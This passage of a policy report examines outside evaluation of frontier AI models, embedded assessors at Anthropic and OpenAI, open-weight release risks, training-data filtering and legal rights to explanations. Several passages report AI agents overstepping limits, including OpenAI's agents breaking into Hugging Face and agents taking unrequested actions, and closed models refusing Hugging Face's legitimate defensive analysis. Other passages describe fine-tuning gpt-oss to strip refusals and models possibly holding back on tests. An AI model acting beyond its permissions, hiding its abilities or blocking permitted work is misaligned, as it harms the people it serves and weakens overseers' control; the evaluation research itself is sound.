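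System cards also report some outside tests. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. The testers included METR, the American and British government institutes, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of offensive hacking and of whether the model could plan laboratory work.

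OpenAI told the institute that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. Readers are better informed when evaluators also publish their own accounts, as METR did with summaries of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

### Results with and without safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards estimates what it could do for somebody who steals its weights or gets past its refusals, while testing it with safeguards estimates what an ordinary user could get from it. Either result can mislead on its own. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents may still be capable of answering them, and a thief could retrain it to do so. Another chatbot may try to answer every such question, but too poorly to be dangerous.

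Bowen and colleagues therefore proposed that companies report both, and tested four models to show why. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' underlying knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which looked harmless enough that the models almost never refused them. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone making a chemical weapon might ask. They kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe and used another AI system to judge whether each model complied.

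| Model | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If a regulator considers a score above 60% on the chemistry questions too dangerous, GPT-4o and o1 both exceed the limit, but they need different remedies. GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before anyone deploys it. OpenAI could offer o1 through a controlled service, since it usually refuses, but would have to guard the weights closely. Claude and Gemini might be safe even as open-weight models. If the regulator allows scores up to 80%, all four are acceptable, but GPT-4o's tendency to comply is still a reason to worry about its successors.

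The numbers are weak evidence about these models. The compliance rates are based on only 39 requests, so GPT-4o's 50% represents about 20 answers and each of the other rates represents about five. Knowing chemistry facts is also much less than being able to make a weapon. But the exercise shows that o1 and GPT-4o can call for different decisions even though they look alike in one column.

Bowen and colleagues argued that developers need more than one good argument for safety, though some developers could disagree. Even when a model can't help with a weapon, they wrote, its refusal rates show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model, and even a company with excellent safeguards needs to plan for their failure. They also acknowledged the risk that a company may have to create a version without safeguards just to test it, and somebody could steal that version.

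Under the proposal, the public would at least learn whether a model had crossed each capability threshold. Where details were too dangerous to publish, government institutes would receive the full methods and results and write public summaries. The institutes could also test the version of the model without safeguards. This is a sensible use of tiered disclosure. Telling the public that a model has crossed a threshold gives thieves some idea of which model to steal, but they can already guess that the newest models are the most capable.

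### What evaluators gain from deeper access

An evaluation can fail by missing a dangerous ability (a false negative) or by reporting one that the model doesn't really have (a false positive). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that deeper access reduces both errors. They distinguish three levels of access to the model:

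- With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought.
- With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, they can examine all its internal workings and retrain it.

Evaluators who can test only the public version of a model often miss dangerous capabilities, because they may mistake a refusal for an inability. Testing a version that doesn't refuse removes that problem, and reading the model's chain of thought can help show whether it couldn't do a task or held back. Retraining the model can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

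Evaluators get fewer false positives when they have enough time to repeat surprising results and enough information to interpret them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. This looked like impressive reasoning, but people had already posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, and GPT-4 may have learned from them. Only someone who could search the training data would know whether it had. Evaluators face the same doubt when a model answers a hard virology question.

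Evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, who describe other assessments that lasted more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for minor updates and the deepest access for models whose abilities have increased sharply. This would help define the "appropriate" access that the European Code of Practice calls for but doesn't explain.

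Deeper access also creates security risks. An evaluator who can retrain a model and inspect its filters learns how to get past them, which would be useful to an attacker. Next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. A dishonest evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

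Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. The risks are real, though. METR announced in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. The key only gave access to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The theft would have been far more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

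### Evaluators' own secrets

Evaluators also have information to protect, especially their test questions, which a developer could use to train a model to pass the tests. But most evaluators access models through the developer's servers, where the developer could record everything they type.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, which exists when each side needs to know something the other wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer would rather not share. The developer may want to read the evaluator's prompts to check for misuse, but the evaluator wants to keep them private because they make up the test.

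The developer could also let evaluators test one version and then release another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version a unique identifier that reveals nothing about its design. For the larger problem of protecting both sides' secrets during a test, they suggest cryptography and specialised hardware. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools aren't yet efficient enough for reliable use on very large models.

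### METR inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's four assessors

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. This arrangement does more to give evaluators access than to protect both sides' privacy, since people who work on a company's computers can't easily hide their methods from it.

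Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators include the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That acceleration matters for safety because a company might develop dangerous abilities faster than it can build safeguards. The study discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether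 its findings depended on the redacted information. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The motive could be safety, because faster progress at a careless competitor might endanger everyone, or it could equally be commercial. Readers can't tell how much each motive counted, but they can at least learn from METR's notice how much is missing.

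Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why it matters that outsiders read the private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

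Anthropic's public statement was arguably accurate, but it sounded more certain than the company was. Admitting that uncertainty would not have revealed research methods to competitors, so the usual reasons for secrecy hardly apply. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

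In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its argument about risks from automated R&D, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. For that review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

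In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Transluce and Goodfire specialise in tools for understanding how AI models behave and work internally. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

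METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a different arrangement from earlier in the year, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models. METR wrote private reports for the companies, which then approved what METR could disclose.

| Arrangement | What the company may remove | Power to delay or veto |
|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies, February to March 2026 | Non-public information | Companies approved what METR disclosed |
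| METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Non-public information, though METR may say so | No veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | Confidential information | May request a delay |

When Anthropic promised the arrangement in September, the blogger Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal connections to the companies it evaluates. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to give up an audit.

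METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that METR's staff can be critical anyway. The objection that evaluators lack authority is harder to answer, because an AI company can end a voluntary agreement, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Evaluators who want to keep their access have a reason to avoid serious disputes with the company. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but developers will still choose their auditors.

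### The model that British testers didn't get

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to test models before release, so it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved organisations without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access.

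Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. This implied a government role but did not explain it. Later that month, a senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models first and make sure American systems were secure before sharing them. The official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until then. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

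The official also said this was US policy for every new frontier model. But the British institute had tested OpenAI's Astra the same week OpenAI released it, even though OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "critical". Both can be true if American officials had already finished with Astra. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

There is a real security argument for fixing one's own systems before showing anyone else a powerful hacking tool. The argument is weaker when the tool would go only to a small team of testers in an allied government, who might find dangers that American testers had missed. The institute has caught AI agents taking actions that nobody asked for. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI, at a time when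 the White House was refusing to publish the rules for its reviews.

On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. Narayan was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

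### OpenAI's dismissals and what whistleblower law protects

Evaluators also depend on employees speaking frankly to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

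The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

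Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives outsiders confidential access needs rules about who may tell them what, and an employee can break those rules while doing useful safety work. Outsiders would need to see the rules and the messages to judge, and OpenAI has a reason to keep the messages private. Either way, other employees may now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, which would make the evaluators' access less useful.

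California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers if their work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so safety researchers would probably qualify. A developer can't punish these employees for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. For a disclosure to be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's rules for frontier AI.

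To be protected under SB 53, a disclosure must also go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, one of the employee's superiors, or a colleague covered by the law who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

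These provisions don't cover contractors, or employees who work on other things and happen to notice a danger, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government. They cover reports of a serious danger that falls short of SB 53's definition of catastrophe only if the developer has also broken the law. They don't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

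That last omission matters most for the OpenAI dispute. If Korbak's account is right, the disputed communications went to METR, and SB 53 wouldn't protect them just because METR was investigating safety. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had also warned their superiors about a qualifying danger and could connect that warning to their dismissal. Neither side's public account establishes either point.

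Legislators could add evaluators to the list of protected recipients when the developer has already given them confidential access. Companies might object that employees would then share secrets beyond the agreed scope of an evaluation. Legislators could address that concern by protecting only disclosures about catastrophic risk or legal violations, and by requiring evaluators to keep the information confidential.

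## Releasing model weights: openness against security

Anthropic and OpenAI can give an evaluator access to a model and later revoke it. A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently gives everyone much deeper access. Supporters of open weights value the scrutiny and independence this brings, while critics point out that nobody can take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous.

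### What a download allows

Customers of an online service send requests and get answers. Someone who has the weights can also examine the model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, retrain it for a special task, and run it on a private computer. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists further benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026: users send no data back to the developer, pay only for computing, and can rely on a model that nobody can change or withdraw. Some of the institute's safety research requires weights.

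Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender handling real attack commands from an attacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. The model helped the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

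Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's means of preventing misuse. A developer that runs a model as an online service can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to copies on other people's machines. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo that training. The safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered UK AISI's tests.

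### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and books. A model that explains undergraduate chemistry adds almost no risk, but one that guides a novice past a problem no available tool can solve might add a lot.

How much risk an open-weight release adds depends heavily on which models it is compared with. A new open-weight model may be much better than other open models but worse than the best closed ones. If criminals can easily misuse the closed models, the release changes little. If monitoring and filters usually stop them, other open models are the fairer comparison.

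In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. Developers had usually reported how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after changing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead made the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could and tested the result. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

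The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They compared these versions with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

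The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. The released version of gpt-oss was also not a large advance, since an existing open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most biology tests.

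The hacking version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test where their scores could be distinguished. In the simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level competition problem to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

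OpenAI released the gpt-oss models after its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the models didn't reach "High" in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The study's weaknesses could bias its results in either direction. The researchers didn't give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they underestimated those models and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training dataset was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might get more from the model than they did. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

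Wallace and colleagues warned that the marginal-risk test could let developers release a series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, until open-weight models reached a level of risk that nobody would have accepted in one step. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a developer whose competitor was less careful can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk. A fixed limit on absolute risk would prevent this, but a developer that respected the limit would stop publishing weights on reaching it, while others might continue.

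### How far open models had come by July 2026

In its July 2026 analysis, UK AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older, and on long simulated attacks it matched one almost seven months older. A long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

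That analysis didn't cover Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on July 16. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the model's hacking ability. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the best closed models achieved in an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

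The testers also asked the models to carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This suggests that the model could attack a small and poorly defended company if somebody gave it a way in. It doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected one, because the simulated network had no active defenders.

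The testers had switched off the safeguards on the best American models, which the public can't do. For a criminal without access to an unrestricted closed model, GLM-5.2 is therefore a better comparison. Kimi K3 was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, though it seems to add little compared with the American models.

UK AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to find and fix flaws using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A few months may be enough to patch a browser, though probably not every hospital computer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* that biological risks could be much worse, because building defences against a pandemic virus takes years even in the best case. On that view, the same gap could be long enough to defend against hacking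 but far too short to defend against biological weapons.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights).

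A keyword filter flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. The strictest version removed all of them, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In a milder version, an AI classifier checked the flagged documents in a later stage and restored those it classified as harmless. All this filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the answers. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

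The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, but the filtered models were still resistant to retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text.

The protection had a serious gap, because a filtered model could still answer questions about dangerous biology if it was given a document containing the answer, as a search tool might do. A second method, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that people who can find such a document can read it themselves, so the model may add little. A more capable model might add more by explaining the document or combining it with others. The questions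 mostly tested recall, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would stop a frontier model from working out the missing knowledge.

OpenAI had tried a weaker form of filtering on gpt-oss, roughly halving several biology datasets. The model still performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. A model can learn a lot from half a dataset, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

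Two follow-ups in 2026 tried to make the method more precise and harder to reverse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They acknowledged that knowledge with both good and bad uses is hard to filter well, but considered filtering safer than relying on current safeguards added after training. For closed models, they suggested giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one.

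In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and also trained the model to do badly on some of what they had removed. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and filtered out the most medical 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. An attacker had to retrain the largest model, with about a billion parameters, on 2.09 million tokens of medical research before it matched an unfiltered model. With filtering alone, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens.

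The advantage grew with model size, from about three times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion, but the absolute amount was still tiny, at two million tokens, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the text that the largest model trained on. The method also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. When the researchers continued the attack on their two largest models, the advantage over token-level filtering on medical questions disappeared. Methods like these may deter casual misuse, but nobody has shown that they would stop a well-funded attacker who retrains a frontier model.

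### What the law says about weights

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them while preparing to act, or simply promote openness. It recommended monitoring. NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions but wanted to keep that option for future models.

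NTIA conceded that, under this approach, evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous abilities had already been released. The report's advice never became binding, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned it.

That same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The rule exempted published weights, so a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in one of those countries, but not to publish them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

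The government kept its wider export powers and used them in the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says the directive required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, which nobody could have done if the weights had been published.

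The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA, calling on the government to encourage open-weight models while letting developers decide whether to release them. It argued that open-weight models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards. The administration's unpublished testing framework reportedly leaves these models out, which fits this policy. But officials became much more hostile to Chinese open-weight models after the release of Kimi K3.

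Europe's AI Act takes a middle position. A developer doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, or documents for companies that build on its model, if it publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

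The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. It has been in force since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, as TechInformed reported, so the exemption might not cover it even if regulators decided it posed no systemic risk.

The EU's Code of Practice includes a kind of marginal-risk test in its security rules. Developers must protect the weights of models with systemic risk from theft, unless a more capable model is already available to download. This exception is reasonable because a thief would gain little, but it also means that one company's release can reduce the security required of other companies.

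California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois largely copied, doesn't restrict open weights. Large developers must explain how they guard unreleased weights against theft, but the laws treat publishing those weights as a business decision that needs no permission, even though publication gives an attacker the same file that theft would.

### What recent releases disclosed

Open weights reveal a model's exact parameters, but they don't include a record of its training data or the developer's safety tests. OpenAI published its attempts to misuse gpt-oss along with the weights. Moonshot published a technical report with Kimi K3, but the most useful public evidence of the model's hacking ability came from the British and American governments. The two governments released their findings on July 23, four days before Moonshot's announced release date for the weights.

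Such timing is unusual. A former US diplomat wrote in Just Security that the American center tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the government then held the results for months while officials hesitated. Even when testers work quickly, they can't make a developer wait, so Moonshot could have published Kimi K3 whatever they found.

### Would one country's restriction work?

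Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. But companies elsewhere also publish weights. France's Mistral released Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo in December. If the United States barred only its own companies from publishing weights, users could switch to foreign models, and an article in Just Security argues that such a ban would mainly spread Chinese models around the world.

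An American restriction could still matter if an American company were about to release the most dangerous open-weight model yet. Blocking the release would delay attackers, perhaps by several months, until somebody else published an equivalent. The restriction would achieve almost nothing if the blocked model were no better than Kimi K3.

In July 2026, American officials were more interested in keeping Chinese models out. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, explained that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download and copy the weights. It would probably restrain companies with lawyers but not criminals. Anthropic made the same objection, saying that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model. A ban would also have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to investigate the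 July attack.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged the US government not to restrict open weights, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026). Their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), compares open models to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. The comparison is weakest on security, because nobody can patch a released model the way maintainers patch software.

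Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Amodei opposed a ban but doubted the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which free models undercut, and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

China could do more than the United States to slow the release of Chinese models, but it hasn't settled its policy. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "security and controllability". Uren cited reports that Beijing was considering export limits on new open-weight models. Even if China imposed such limits, models that people had already downloaded would remain in use, and developers in other countries could keep publishing their own.

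Washington might have more influence over the chips developers need for training. A White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance. Chip controls could slow the next Chinese model, whether or not its developer planned to publish it, but they would not affect models that already exist.

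Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but acknowledged that they would work only if China took part. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument that bans are a terrible idea but that open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. For open weights, testers would have to run these tests before publication and include versions they had deliberately altered, as OpenAI did. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists testing under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

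An American law that let officials block a release after a bad result would also face a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to require permission before people publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

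## Duties to explain decisions, and reasoning that companies keep hidden

Someone who has been refused a loan needs to know why, and has little use for the model's weights. European and American laws both give people some right to an explanation. Companies object that explanations reveal trade secrets and help people cheat, and a few detailed explanations can be enough to copy a simple model. A newer problem is that reasoning models write out text that looks like an explanation, but most developers hide it, and it doesn't always reflect what produced the answer.

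### Rights to an explanation in Europe and the United States

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This right covers at least decisions that a company makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. An agency therefore can't avoid the duty to explain just because a lender's employee makes the final choice.

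Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes priority when both would apply.

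Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. The amendments that the Council of the EU (2026) adopted that summer postpone only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But those sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, gives December 2, 2027 as the date those rules start to apply to Annex III systems. The text supports two readings of whether anyone can use the right before then. A lender could argue that nobody can, because no system yet counts as high-risk. An applicant could reply that legislators chose which provisions to postpone and did not postpone Article 86.

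Some applicants may have to wait much longer. If a private lender's system is already in use by December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly.

American law has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but they don't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can cite "length of residence", for example, without saying that the period was too short. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection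 Bureau advised lenders that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons.

| | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 | US credit notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Automated decisions with significant effects | Decisions based on most Annex III systems, with significant adverse effects | Credit refusals and some other unfavourable credit decisions |
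| Who must explain | The organisation controlling the personal data | The organisation using the AI system | The lender |
| What the person gets | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The specific principal reasons |

The American notice gives the least information of these, but it is the easiest to enforce because a refused applicant can see whether it lists any reasons. Some states have added their own duties, including Colorado, which has done so for consumers. In Europe, people have had to go to court to find out how much detail they can demand.

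### A refused phone contract and a claimed trade secret

The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency appealed, saying that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her anything more.

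In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", but this didn't let her understand how it had reached her score. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new since the judgment.

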